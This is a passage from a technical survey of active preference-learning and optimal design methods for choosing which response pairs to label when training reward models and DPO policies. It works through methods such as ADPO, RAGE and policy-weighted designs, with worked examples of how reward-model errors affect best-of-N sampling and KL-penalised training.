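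In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on the 5% of the data chosen by the practical version of APO was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A second test used the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma and Anthropic's preference data, with a training pool designed to include many close pairs (4,500 of the 8,000 had a reward gap below 1). The language model trained with APO's reward model won 60% of comparisons against the one whose reward model was trained on randomly chosen pairs. Another reward model supplied the labels and also judged the winners, so these results don't show how well APO works with inconsistent human labellers.

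Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the weights and apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that the policy π that maximises reward, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the initial policy π₀, determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt:

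r(x,a) = β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + a term in x.

The term in x cancels within a pair, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice in terms of π. Training then adjusts π to maximise the likelihood of the labels.

Kveton and colleagues assume a log-linear policy, with π(a|x) proportional to exp(θᵀφ(x,a)). The log-odds of a choice, or logit, is then β(θᵀz − b), where b is the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities under π₀. The information matrix is the weighted sum from before times β². Their target is the maximum logit error,

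max β|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| over all pairs in the dataset,

where θ* is the best DPO policy of this form. The known quantity b cancels, so this is the uniform reward error of the reward that the policy implies. It also limits the error in any predicted win probability to a quarter of its value, because the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4.

ADPO refits θ, then selects for labelling the unlabelled pair with the largest w(z)·zᵀH⁻¹z, the one that raises log det H the most. In the two-pair example, this rule would lead to the even split if the same pair could be labelled repeatedly. A second version, ADPO+, is for data that already have labels. It estimates the weights once from the full dataset and then selects a subset to train on, so it saves computation but not labelling.

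For both versions, Kveton and colleagues prove that the maximum logit error is of order d/√n up to logarithms. Their proof uses an ellipsoid, and they remark that a union bound over the N pairs in the dataset would instead give √(d log N/n). They allow each pair only one label, which is realistic when every question goes to a single annotator. Because of this, the proof requires the remaining pairs to stay as informative as those already used, up to a constant factor that they do not bound.

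The experiments used preference problems built from two image datasets, with 384 features and 65,536 pairs each. On the first, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 labelled pairs to match the maximum logit error that uniform sampling reached with 32,768, and fewer than 16,384 to match the unweighted version of APO at 32,768. The second dataset showed the same pattern. ADPO, which has to learn the weights as it goes, came second on this measure and was never worse than uniform sampling or APO. Its rule does not directly minimise the largest error, but it probably did well partly because the pairs share features, so a label on a close pair also improves the predictions for lopsided ones. This cannot happen in the two-pair example, where the pairs are orthogonal and a label on one does not improve the prediction for the other.

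Results were less clear on real text, where Kveton and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3 on pairs selected from 5,000 Nectar prompts. ADPO+ gave the highest likelihood and the widest margin between preferred and rejected responses, but no method was consistently best at predicting which response people preferred. The researchers attribute this to the many pairs whose two responses were similar in quality, since a small change in the model can reverse their predicted order.

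## Narrowing the target as labels arrive

A design with the same precision for every pair uses many labels on pairs whose order is already clear. If one response leads another by 2, an error of 0.5 can't change their order, but if the lead is 0.1, the same error can. A method that looks at the labels as they arrive can stop comparing the first pair and use its remaining labels on the second. Bandit researchers call this problem pure exploration, because only the accuracy of the final answer counts, not the rewards collected during learning. Soare and colleagues aim to find the best item with an error probability of at most δ, using as few labels as possible. The number of labels isn't fixed in advance, because the method stops once the answer is certain enough.

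### The gap-weighted lower bound

Let a* be the feature vector of the best response to a prompt, and let y = a* − a for each rival a. The reward gap is θᵀy. With n labels of unit noise, the standard error of the predicted gap is √(yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y/n), and it has to be small compared with the gap itself. The number of labels must therefore exceed some multiple of yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y/(θᵀy)² for every rival. The best achievable value of the largest such ratio is

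ψ* = min over λ of max yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y / (θᵀy)² over all rivals.

Fiez and colleagues prove that no method can do with fewer than the order of ψ* labels. Their proof compares the true weights θ with alternative weights θ′ under which a rival draws level with the best response. After n labels, the expected log-likelihood ratio between the two is n(θ − θ′)ᵀV(λ)(θ − θ′)/2. Among all alternatives with yᵀθ′ = 0, the hardest to tell apart from θ has the ratio

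n(θᵀy)² / (2yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y).

A method that errs with probability at most δ, whatever θ is, needs enough labels to raise this ratio to log(1/(2.4δ)) for every rival. The expected number of labels is therefore at least

2ψ* log(1/(2.4δ)).

The version of the bound from Fiez and colleagues omits the factor of 2 that Degenne and colleagues include, so it is valid but half as strong. The shares λ in the bound are averages over the whole process, so the bound also covers methods whose questions depend on earlier answers.

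Degenne and colleagues also point out that ψ* is the value of an ordinary transductive design whose targets are the rescaled vectors y/(θᵀy), so the optimality condition for transductive designs applies unchanged. But the rescaling requires the true gaps, and even listing the targets requires knowing which response is best.

### Why a fixed design can need d times as many labels

Fiez and colleagues show how many more labels a fixed design can need when θ is unknown. Their example has d/2 couples of nearly identical items, where each couple has its own two features. Only the couple containing the best item needs a fine measurement, because all the other items are clearly worse. Suppose the fine measurement takes m labels. Someone who knows θ needs on the order of d + m labels in total. A fixed design must use m labels on every couple, because any of them could contain the best item, so it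 needs on the order of d·m. With 100 features and m = 10,000, that is 500,000 labels for the 50 couples instead of roughly 10,000.

The loss is this large only when a few close rivals determine the difficulty. If all the gaps are about equal, no target is much harder than the others, so narrowing helps little.

### RAGE round by round

Fiez and colleagues' algorithm RAGE (randomised adaptive gap elimination) approaches ψ* without knowing θ. For K responses to one prompt, round t goes as follows:

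1. Take all differences among the surviving responses as the target set Yₜ and compute the transductive design for it.
2. Collect 8 · 4ᵗ⁺¹ · (1 + ε) · ρ(Yₜ) · log(K²t²/δ) labels according to this design, where ε allows for rounding.
3. Fit θ by least squares to this round's labels alone.
4. Drop every response that trails another survivor by at least 1/2ᵗ⁺² in predicted reward.
5. If more than one response is left, start the next round, which halves the threshold.

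In round t, RAGE collects enough labels to keep the error of every target difference below 1/2ᵗ⁺² with high probability. When this holds, the best response cannot appear to trail another by that much, so it survives. A response with a true gap of at least twice the threshold appears to trail the best by at least the threshold and is eliminated. RAGE targets all differences among the survivors because the best response is still unknown. As shown earlier, this requires at most four times as many labels as targeting only the pairs that contain the best response.

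Suppose a prompt has 16 responses with one-hot features, the second-best response has a reward 1/16 below the best, and the other 14 have rewards at least 1/4 below the best. The first round eliminates those 14, and ρ falls from 15 to 1. The table uses δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2.

| Round | Largest error | Labels used by RAGE | Labels if all 16 stayed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 19,700 | 19,700 |
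| 2 | 1/16 | 6,100 | 91,500 |
| 3 | 1/32 | 26,400 | 395,800 |

RAGE finishes after about 52,200 labels. A fixed design with a target error of 1/32 on every pair from the start would need about 315,000.

The same reasoning gives the general guarantee. All responses remaining in round t have gaps of at most 1/2ᵗ, so ψ* is at least 4ᵗ times the value of ρ for the pairs that contain the best response. Each round therefore needs at most a constant times ψ* comparisons, ignoring the logarithmic factor, and there are about log₂(1/Δ) rounds, where Δ is the smallest gap. Fiez and colleagues suspect that the factor for the number of rounds is unnecessary.

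An algorithm that is optimal up to logarithms can still exceed the lower bound by a large constant factor. In the example with 16 responses, the lower bound is under 2,000 labels, and RAGE uses more than 25 times as many. Part of the excess comes from cautious confidence bounds. Degenne and colleagues report that the usual stopping rules for this problem produce error rates orders of magnitude below the permitted δ. Their algorithm, LinGame, attains the lower bound exactly in the limit as δ goes to zero. It treats the choice of labels as a game against an opponent who picks the most confusing alternative θ′. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) also reaches the lower bound, by re-estimating θ with least squares and keeping each comparison's share of the labels close to the optimal design for that estimate.

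### Two nearly parallel front-runners

In Soare and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier, the best arm e₁ has a rival at a small angle α to it, and the measurements that separate the two are those of e₂, a clearly worse arm. An ordinary bandit algorithm, which learns about each arm only from that arm's own rewards, would stop measuring e₂ early and keep measuring the two leaders. RAGE also discards e₂ as a candidate, but it can still measure e₂. Once only the two leaders remain, the design only has to estimate the difference between them, so it moves nearly all the measurements to e₂.

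A language model's two best answers to a prompt might be nearly identical, with one slightly more polite, so labellers can hardly tell them apart. Comparing a polite answer with a rude one shows much faster how highly people value politeness, and the linear reward gives politeness the same weight when comparing the two best answers. This inference fails if politeness matters less between two good answers than between two bad ones.

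In the version of the benchmark that Fiez and colleagues simulate, α is 0.01 and the best arm has a reward of 2. The gap is therefore 0.0001, and ψ* is about 10,000, a tenth of the ratio for an even spread over ten axes. With their weights, the gap is of order α², so the number of samples an adaptive design needs grows as the angle shrinks. Fiez and colleagues put that number at roughly d whatever the angle because they take the gap to be about α.

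Degenne and colleagues ran the benchmark in two dimensions with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. LinGame needed 7,135 measurements on average over 100 runs, with 5,119 on e₂ and only 104 on the close rival. An earlier algorithm for structured bandits needed 8,705, with 4,987 on e₂ and 1,775 on the close rival. They also compare an optimal design, which puts 95% of the measurements on e₂, with an even split over the two axes. They print lower bounds of 369 and 2,882 for the two designs, but their formula gives a ratio of about 1.8, and with two axes the ratio can't exceed 2 for a single target. The advantage of adapting is small here because d is small.

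### The RAGE simulations

Fiez and colleagues ran four simulations with δ = 0.05 and 20 repetitions each, and no algorithm returned the wrong item. On the benchmark, RAGE came close to an oracle that samples from the design for the true θ, and clearly beat the fixed XY-allocation. Soare and colleagues' adaptive method did about as well as RAGE.

Two other simulations compared RAGE with adaptive methods. The first had many nearly duplicate arms in two dimensions, each with a gap of about 0.3 to the best arm. LinGapE, which picks a new arm after every measurement, begins by sampling each arm once, so the number of measurements it needed grew in proportion to the number of arms. RAGE concentrated on the one arm that gave information about all the duplicates at once. The second simulation drew the arms at random from a sphere in five dimensions and placed θ near the two closest. RAGE needed far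 fewer measurements than ALBA, an elimination method that computes its designs for the items themselves instead of their differences.

In the last simulation, the learner could query only the d coordinate axes, while the items were d/2 of those axes plus a near-copy of each. RAGE again did much better than the fixed allocation, as expected from the argument about couples.

The conditions were favourable because the noise was normal with a known variance, the rewards were exactly linear, and the simulated problems had either one very close rival or many redundant ones. LinGapE also remains strong in small problems. When Degenne and colleagues tested 20 random arms in 6 to 12 dimensions, it was the only competitor their algorithms did not beat, although nobody has proved it optimal.

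Jun and colleagues extend RAGE to yes/no comparisons in RAGE-GLM, with the difference vectors as queries and the responses as items. RAGE-GLM computes the weights w(z) from the previous round's estimate of θ. The design also has to satisfy the burn-in condition for the whole query set in every round. Narrowing the target therefore doesn't reduce the number of comparisons until reaching the required precision takes more of them than satisfying that condition.

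### The correct sign for every pair

RAGE returns a single response, but developers usually want a reward model. In *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, Zhao and Jun (2026) set a goal better suited to a reward model, which is to get the sign of θᵀz right for every pair in the pool with probability at least 1 − δ. They object to regret as a measure because a model that finds the best of three responses has zero regret even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order.

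The same argument as before leads to their objective,

ρ* = min over λ of max zᵀH(λ,θ)⁻¹z / (θᵀz)² over all z in Q.

The estimate of a pair's reward difference needs a small variance only if the difference is small. For two orthogonal pairs, as in the last section, but with gaps of 0.5 and 4, the label weights are 0.235 and 0.0177. Minimising the larger reward variance would put 93% of the labels on the pair with the larger gap. Zhao and Jun's objective puts 83% on the pair with the smaller gap, and needs only a twelfth as many labels to separate both gaps from zero by the same number of standard errors. An even split needs 1.7 times as many labels as Zhao and Jun's optimum.

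Their algorithm has a warm-up phase and a main phase. The warm-up labels pairs according to an unweighted G-optimal design to get a first estimate of θ. It requires a known lower limit on the weights w(z). The main phase starts with all pairs active and ε = 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute a design for the active pairs, with weights from the latest estimate, that also satisfies the burn-in condition for the whole pool.
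2. Collect enough labels to bring the error on every active pair down to ε.
3. Fit θ to the new labels and drop every pair whose predicted reward difference exceeds ε in absolute value, since its sign is settled.
4. Halve ε.

When no pair is left, the algorithm sends every pair it queried in the main phase to labellers again and fits the final reward model only to the new answers.

The number of labels is at most of order ρ* times logarithms, plus terms for the warm-up and the burn-in. In the later version of the paper, Zhao and Jun also show that every method needs at least

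(8/κ) · ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ))

labels, where 1/κ is the smallest weight that the assumed limit on the gaps allows. For gaps up to 2, the factor 8/κ is 0.84, so ρ* describes the true difficulty well. For gaps up to 4 it is 0.14, and the lower bound is correspondingly weaker.

The additional terms can be far larger than ρ*. For a pool of 24,000 pairs with 12 features and weights of at least 0.1, the warm-up formula gives about 16 million labels at δ = 0.05. The burn-in condition is also stricter than the precision requirement in each of the first five rounds, so the design doesn't narrow until ε reaches 1/32. The algorithm is therefore mainly useful for proving that ρ* is the right quantity to aim for.

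### Interval half-width minus estimated margin

For practical use Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule. After each answer, compute a confidence interval for every reward difference in the pool, with half-width D(z), and ask about the pair with the largest value of

D(z) − |zᵀθ̂|.

This is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. It is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2 for the earlier interval from −0.2 to 0.3, and 1 − 4 = −3 for the one from 3 to 5. A rule based only on widths, such as APO's, would choose the second pair. Uncertainty sampling, like entropy sampling, picks the pair with the smallest |zᵀθ̂|. It ignores the widths, so it may keep picking a close pair that it has already measured well. The greedy rule doesn't require computing a design or limiting the weights.

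Zhao and Jun prove the greedy rule's advantage in one case. The pool has d orthogonal pairs, all with a reward difference of 1 except the last, whose difference is ε < 1/4. The number of labels needed to determine the sign of a pair's difference is proportional to 1/(w(z)(θᵀz)²). A G-optimal rule keeps the variances equal, so it samples every pair about equally often. The last pair needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, so the total is of order d/ε². The greedy rule stops sampling a pair once its sign is determined, which reduces the total to order d + 1/ε². For 12 pairs and ε = 0.1, with the weights included, the G-optimal rule needs about 13 times as many labels.

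The proof uses Jun and colleagues' fixed-design interval, although the greedy rule picks pairs based on earlier answers. Orthogonal pairs are the most favourable case for dropping, since labels on the eleven easy pairs give no information about the twelfth. In a real pool the pairs share features, so a G-optimal design's labels on easy pairs are less wasted. The rule is also inefficient when a pair is almost tied. With ε = 0.001, settling the last sign takes on the order of a million labels, even though a mistake would barely reduce the reward.

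### Experiments on preference data

The first version of the paper tests the greedy rule on three public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Nectar and UltraFeedback. Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward on frozen embeddings from Gemma 2, requested labels in batches of 50, and averaged test accuracy over 50 random splits. They compared the rule with random sampling, uncertainty sampling, APO, a greedy D-optimal rule and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose sign is still uncertain.

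The greedy rule was the most accurate on the Anthropic and UltraFeedback data throughout. On Nectar it led early, but uncertainty sampling caught up. On the Anthropic data, the D-optimal rule did well at first and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and ended close to the greedy rule. This fits the formula, in which D(z) dominates while the intervals are wide and |zᵀθ̂| matters more as they shrink. Every pair in these datasets has a single recorded label, so the experiments could not test asking about close pairs repeatedly, which the theory relies on.

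The later version adds a test closer to how developers use a reward model. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses, and each reward model trained on the Anthropic data picked one. Two larger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then scored the picks. The model trained with the greedy rule picked responses that scored higher on average than those of all five alternatives, at three labelling budgets and with both scoring models. The improvement was largest over selective sampling and smaller over the D-optimal rule, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The D-optimal rule is therefore a strong competitor for choosing among new responses, even though it doesn't target signs.

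A synthetic experiment tests a practical version of the two-phase algorithm on 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs have reward differences between 0.61 and 1. The other forty have differences of about 0.045 to 0.09 and short difference vectors that, apart from their reward component, all lie along one direction. The warm-up takes only 75 labels, ε shrinks by 30% per round instead of by half, and every fit uses all the labels so far. A sign counts as settled when the estimated interval for the reward difference excludes zero. After 10,048 labels, and again after 20,000, this version had settled more signs than any of the five alternatives. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept selecting the forty close pairs, which provided little information about the other directions. The algorithm is designed to settle signs in this sense, and Zhao and Jun do not report how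 many of the signs were right.

### What adapting costs

A fixed design needs one round of labelling, while RAGE needs about six if the smallest gap is 0.01. With batches of 50, the greedy rule needs a hundred rounds to collect 5,000 labels, and each round means waiting for annotators. Every round also relies on the current reward model to choose the next pairs. Liu and colleagues caution that such methods often use local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good these are for deep networks.

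Adapting also biases the data. Suppose two responses are exactly tied, and a developer asks one labeller, stops if the first response wins, and asks a second labeller otherwise. The first response's share of wins is 1 with probability ½, ½ with probability ¼, and 0 with probability ¼, so it averages 0.625 when the true probability is 0.5. The fixed-design confidence bound does not cover stopping rules like this. Some bounds hold for any adaptive choice of pairs, but Soare and colleagues report that adapting widens the bound by a factor of √d. Keeping the same guaranteed error then takes about d times as many labels, which can cancel all the labels saved by adapting.

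RAGE avoids the extra factor by fitting each round's labels separately, since the pairs within a round don't depend on that round's answers. But this discards data. In the example with 16 responses, the final fit leaves out 25,800 of the 52,200 labels. Zhao and Jun need a single reward model that is accurate on all pairs, including those settled in early rounds, so they ask all the main-phase questions again, which doubles the labels for that phase. The greedy rule and the practical version of the two-phase algorithm skip the fresh sample and reuse all their data, so the confidence bound doesn't cover them.

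Even with the fresh sample, the proof in the February 2026 version has a gap. It shows that the round's fit and the final fit are both within ε of the truth for a pair dropped in that round. But if the predicted difference is just above ε, the true difference is positive but may be smaller than ε, so the final fit could still get the sign wrong. Dropping pairs only when the prediction exceeds 2ε would close the gap, but would require more labels by a constant factor.

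The greedy rule can show which response is better while leaving the size of the reward difference uncertain. It stops selecting a pair once the pair's interval excludes zero, even if that interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9, which means the better response could win anywhere from 52% to 98% of the time. Labels on other pairs may narrow the interval, but the objective doesn't require it. A G-optimal design would continue to narrow it, so a developer who needs to know how much better a response is has a reason to prefer that design, even when it takes more labels to get the signs right.

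## Which pairs matter for the policy that is trained

Developers usually use a reward model to train a policy or to pick the best of several responses, so an error matters only if it makes the result worse. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it, and call for a design criterion that directly targets the trained model's performance. Which pairs such a criterion should favour depends largely on how strongly training optimizes the learned reward.

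### What a small uniform error guarantees

If every predicted reward difference between responses to the same prompt is within ε of the true difference, the response with the highest learned reward has a true reward at most ε below the best, as in the analysis of ODPO. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. For any N, the true reward of that response is at most ε below the best of the N.

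In RLHF, developers train a policy π to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where the response a comes from π and π₀ is the initial policy. KL(π‖π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over responses from π. Let π* maximise J, and let π̂ maximise Ĵ, the same objective with the learned reward r̂ in place of r. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*),

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] − [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)].

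The KL penalties cancel within each bracket, which leaves only reward errors. With e = r̂ − r, the right-hand side is the average of e(x,b) − e(x,a), where b comes from π̂ and a from π*. Each of these terms is the error in one predicted reward difference, so the loss J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most ε.

The argument holds for every β, and for any other penalty that does not involve the reward. If training stops short of the maximum of Ĵ, the shortfall adds to the loss.

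### One overrated response

A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose a prompt has 100 responses that are equally likely under π₀. Ninety-nine have reward 4 and one has reward 0, but the reward model gives the bad one a 5 and scores the others correctly. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs contain the bad response, so 98% of the predicted differences are exact and the average error is 0.1. But maximising the learned reward selects the bad response, whose true reward is 4 lower than that of any other response.

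Best-of-N sampling makes the same mistake whenever the bad response is in the sample. That happens 4% of the time for N = 4, 15% for N = 16 and 63% for N = 100.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem in general. Let m be the root mean squared error of the learned reward over responses from π₀. The coverage C of a policy π is the average of π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) over responses from π, so it is large if π favours responses that π₀ rarely produces. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error over responses from π is at most m√C. In the example, m is 0.5 and a policy that always gives the bad response has C = 100, so the bound is 5, which equals the error on that response.

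They prove that this growth is unavoidable. For any method of picking the response, there is a problem on which it falls m√C/4 short of some policy with coverage at most C. For best-of-N, the loss can be of order m√N, up to logarithms. Choosing N well limits the loss to order m^(2/3), but that requires knowing roughly how accurate the reward model is. They also saw the effect on grade-school maths problems, where the accuracy of best-of-N rose with N and then fell, even though the chosen answers had high learned reward.

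### The KL penalty turns the loss into a variance

A KL penalty keeps the policy near π₀, so large errors on rare responses may do less harm. Han and colleagues start from an exact formula for the loss. The policy that maximises J is

π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives the relation that DPO relies on, with β log Z(x) as the term in x. If we substitute this into J(π), the terms in π₀ cancel and J(π) becomes the average of β log Z(x) minus β KL(π‖π*). The first part is the same for every policy, and the second is zero for π*. Therefore

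J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

The trained policy π̂ has the same form with r̂ in place of r, so π̂ is proportional to π* exp(e/β). Let q_t be the policy proportional to π* exp(te/β), which moves from π* at t = 0 to π̂ at t = 1. The derivative of KL(q_t‖π*) with respect to t is t/β² times the variance of e under q_t. Integrating gives

loss = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t · Var_{q_t}(e) dt.

This formula sharpens the earlier guarantee. If every predicted difference is correct to within ε, then e has a range of at most ε on each prompt, so its variance is at most ε²/4 under any policy. The loss is then at most ε²/(8β), which is smaller than ε whenever ε is below 8β. For ε = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 instead of 0.4.

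If the errors are small compared with β, the policy q_t stays close to π* all the way, and

loss ≈ Var_{π*}(e) / (2β).

A variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws. The loss is therefore about 1/(4β) times the mean squared error of the predicted differences, averaged over pairs of responses from the optimal policy. With n labels of unit noise, the squared error for a pair with difference vector y is yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y/n on average. Writing M for the average of yyᵀ over pairs from π*, we get an expected loss of about

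tr(M V(λ)⁻¹) / (4βn).

The matching design criterion is thus a trace rather than a maximum. It belongs to the same family as Yu and colleagues' average-variance criterion, and it weights each target pair by how often π* produces it. A pair that π* almost never produces therefore contributes little to the criterion, even if its variance factor is large.

The example with 100 responses shows what the approximation can miss.

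| β | Probability that π̂ gives the bad response | Actual loss | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.107 | 0.0023 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.31 | 0.00008 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.4 | practically 0 |

As β falls, π* produces the bad response less and less often, so that response's weight in the criterion goes to zero. Over the same range, π̂ comes to produce it almost every time. A design weighted by π* would therefore use very few labels on the one response that makes the trained policy perform badly.

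Small values of β are common. Han and colleagues use β = 0.1 in their largest experiment. At that value, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The second-order formula then holds only for reward errors well below 0.1, and an error of 0.1 changes a 50% win probability by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Designing for the optimal policy

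The criterion that Han and colleagues minimise is

tr(I(θ*) Σ⁺),

where θ* now stands for the weights of the optimal policy. For a log-linear policy, I(θ*) is the covariance matrix of the features over responses from π*, averaged over prompts, and equals M/2. The matrix Σ is β²V(λ), and Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The criterion therefore ranks designs exactly as tr(M V(λ)⁻¹) does. Like Dope, it leaves out the weights w(z).

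They prove lower and upper bounds on the loss of a policy trained with DPO, both proportional to this trace divided by n. The lower bound says that once n is large enough, the loss of any method, averaged over a smooth prior on θ*, is at least β/(2n) times the average trace. In the notation used here, this bound is tr(M V(λ)⁻¹)/(4βn), the same expression as the unit-noise approximation above.

The two bounds, which the paper describes as matching, depend on the design and on n in the same way, but their constants are far apart. For log-linear policies, the upper bound on the expected loss has an extra factor of d and is at least 8d times the lower bound, or 96 times with 12 features. The factor d enters because the proof bounds the estimation error in all directions together and then multiplies by the trace. The normal approximation has no such factor, so the factor is probably an artefact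 of the proof. Until someone removes it, the bounds alone cannot show that a design with half the trace gives a better policy.

A larger difficulty is that π* depends on the reward, which has not been learned yet. The proposed solution is to compute the design for π₀ instead. A second theorem shows that this plug-in design is nearly optimal if the weights θ₀ of the initial policy are close enough to θ*. When both the reward and the log-probabilities are linear in the features, θ* − θ₀ equals the reward weights divided by β. The plug-in design is therefore nearly optimal when the penalty is strong compared with the rewards, which is also when the second-order formula holds.

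The theorem's constants are too large for a developer to use it to judge how close θ₀ must be to θ*. With 12 features, 16 responses per prompt, and feature vectors and logits no larger than 1, the theorem's bound on the plug-in design's trace is more than a billion times the optimum when θ₀ is 0.1 from θ*, and the theorem may not apply at that distance. Most of that factor comes from a lower bound on the probability of the rarest response, which enters the constant to the fourth power.

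To illustrate the risk, suppose one prompt has three responses with one-hot features, and π₀ gives them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The table lists the variance of the reward error under π*, multiplied by n, for numerical labels with unit-variance noise. In the last column, the reward of response 3 is 2 higher than that of each other response and β is 0.5, so π* gives response 3 with probability 0.53.

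| Design | Shares (1 v 2, 1 v 3, 2 v 3) | Largest factor | Variance if π* = π₀ | Variance if response 3 is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Weighted by π₀ | 0.738, 0.131, 0.131 | 4.1 | 0.38 | 1.10 |

If the optimal policy resembles the initial one, the weighted design needs 27% fewer labels than the even split. If training should instead make the rare response more likely, the weighted design needs 80% more labels than the even split, because it uses most of them on two responses that the initial policy already produces often.

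The even split is the G-optimal design here. In general, when every variance factor in the pool is at most d, the variance of the reward error under any policy over that pool is at most d/(2n). This guarantee does not require knowing π*.

### Tests of the policy-weighted design

The experiments begin with a synthetic problem in which each response has its own reward, the true rewards lie close together, and π₀ is far from uniform. The plug-in design did almost exactly as well as an oracle design computed from the true θ*. Both clearly beat an even split over all pairs. A heuristic that drew both responses of each pair according to π₀ performed worst, and extra labels hardly helped it.

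The second-order formula does not explain that last result. If the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to π₀(a)π₀(b), and π* equals π₀, the trace equals that of the even split. The heuristic is close to this rule, so the formula predicts similar losses for the heuristic and the even split. Rare responses probably received so few labels that some of their estimated rewards were much too high, and training then made those responses more probable, as in the table for the overrated response.

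The second synthetic test used the pool of 24,000 pairs and 12 features described earlier. The plug-in design's loss was 4% to 44% lower than Dope's, depending on the budget, and 58% to 61% lower than that of ActiveDPO, a method for choosing pairs during DPO training that was restricted here to a single batch. These figures are averages over five randomly generated problems with 20 repetitions each. The model's assumptions hold exactly in this test, which is the only one that compares the trace criterion with a D-optimal design.

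For a test on real text, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the reward. They tried two kinds of selection:

- From 1,000 prompts with two responses each, the design chose 175 pairs to label. The baseline took the first 175.
- For each of 175 prompts with eight responses, the design chose one pair. The baseline compared the first two responses.

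They then ran DPO with seven values of β between 0.05 and 5. In both cases, training on the selected pairs gave a better balance between reward and divergence from π₀.

The largest experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 labelled pairs from Anthropic's preference data. The team compressed the model's hidden states to 128 features, computed the design, and sampled 50% or 60% of the pairs according to it. For each method and sampling temperature, GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers to 500 test prompts with the answers people had preferred in the dataset. Training on the selected pairs gave a higher win rate than training on the first pairs in the file at all three temperatures.

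Both real-text baselines select pairs arbitrarily, so these results show that the design beats arbitrary selection, but not whether minimising a trace beats minimising the worst factor. Each example in the Anthropic data has only one pair, so the design determined which prompts to use, but not which responses to compare for a given prompt.

### When only the order is right

Designs that aim for the correct sign of every reward difference guarantee that the response with the highest learned reward is the best in the pool. If some signs are wrong, the damage depends on how the developer measures success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by the win rate, the probability that a response beats a random one from π₀. They define the sign error as the share of pairs from π₀ that the learned reward orders incorrectly,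 counting each disagreement about a tie as half.

Best-of-N gives any particular response at most N times as often as π₀ does. It therefore loses win rate at most on the order of N times the sign error, up to a logarithmic factor, plus a term for good responses that the sample misses. In the example with 100 responses, N times the sign error is 8% for N = 4 but 200% for N = 100, which makes the bound useless. Sriraman and Block suggest a variant that picks at random from the top 1/M of the sample by learned reward. With a large sample and M = 10, this variant gives the overrated response about 10% of the time, and drawing more samples does not raise this rate.

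They also prove that the win-rate guarantee doesn't extend to the expected reward. In the example, choosing the bad response lowers the win rate by 50 percentage points whether its true reward is 0 or −1,000. They consider the win rate the more natural measure because labellers only compare responses, and a numerical reward may have no meaning beyond the order it implies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the size of a reward difference has an observable meaning, because it determines how often people choose the better response.

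The sizes of reward differences also matter to a policy trained with a KL penalty, even if every sign is right. Doubling all the learned rewards changes no sign, but has the same effect on training as halving the penalty coefficient β. Sizes also matter when the policy can't improve on some prompts without getting worse on others. Suppose a style of answering is better by 0.1 on nine prompts and worse by 5 on a tenth, and the policy can't vary its style between them. A reward model that gets all ten signs right but makes every difference 1 would give the style a higher average reward, even though the style lowers the true reward by an average of 0.41 per prompt.

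### Policies that could still be optimal

A target can also consist of whole policies. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) choose queries that help to distinguish between the policies that might still be optimal. In their example, a robot has four steps to collect food for a person, and it can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be optimal, and both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot needs ratings for only the apple and the corn instead of all four items.

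If the reward is linear, the expected reward of a policy is θᵀf, where f is the average feature vector of the policy's outputs. The target vectors are the differences f₁ − f₂ between pairs of candidate policies. For language models, each target vector is an average of difference vectors over many prompts. Since the variance factor is convex, a target vector's factor is at most the average of the per-prompt factors, and it is often much smaller because errors on different prompts partly cancel.

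The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the current posterior distribution and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query that gives the most information about this difference.
4. Update the posterior, and renew the candidates from time to time.

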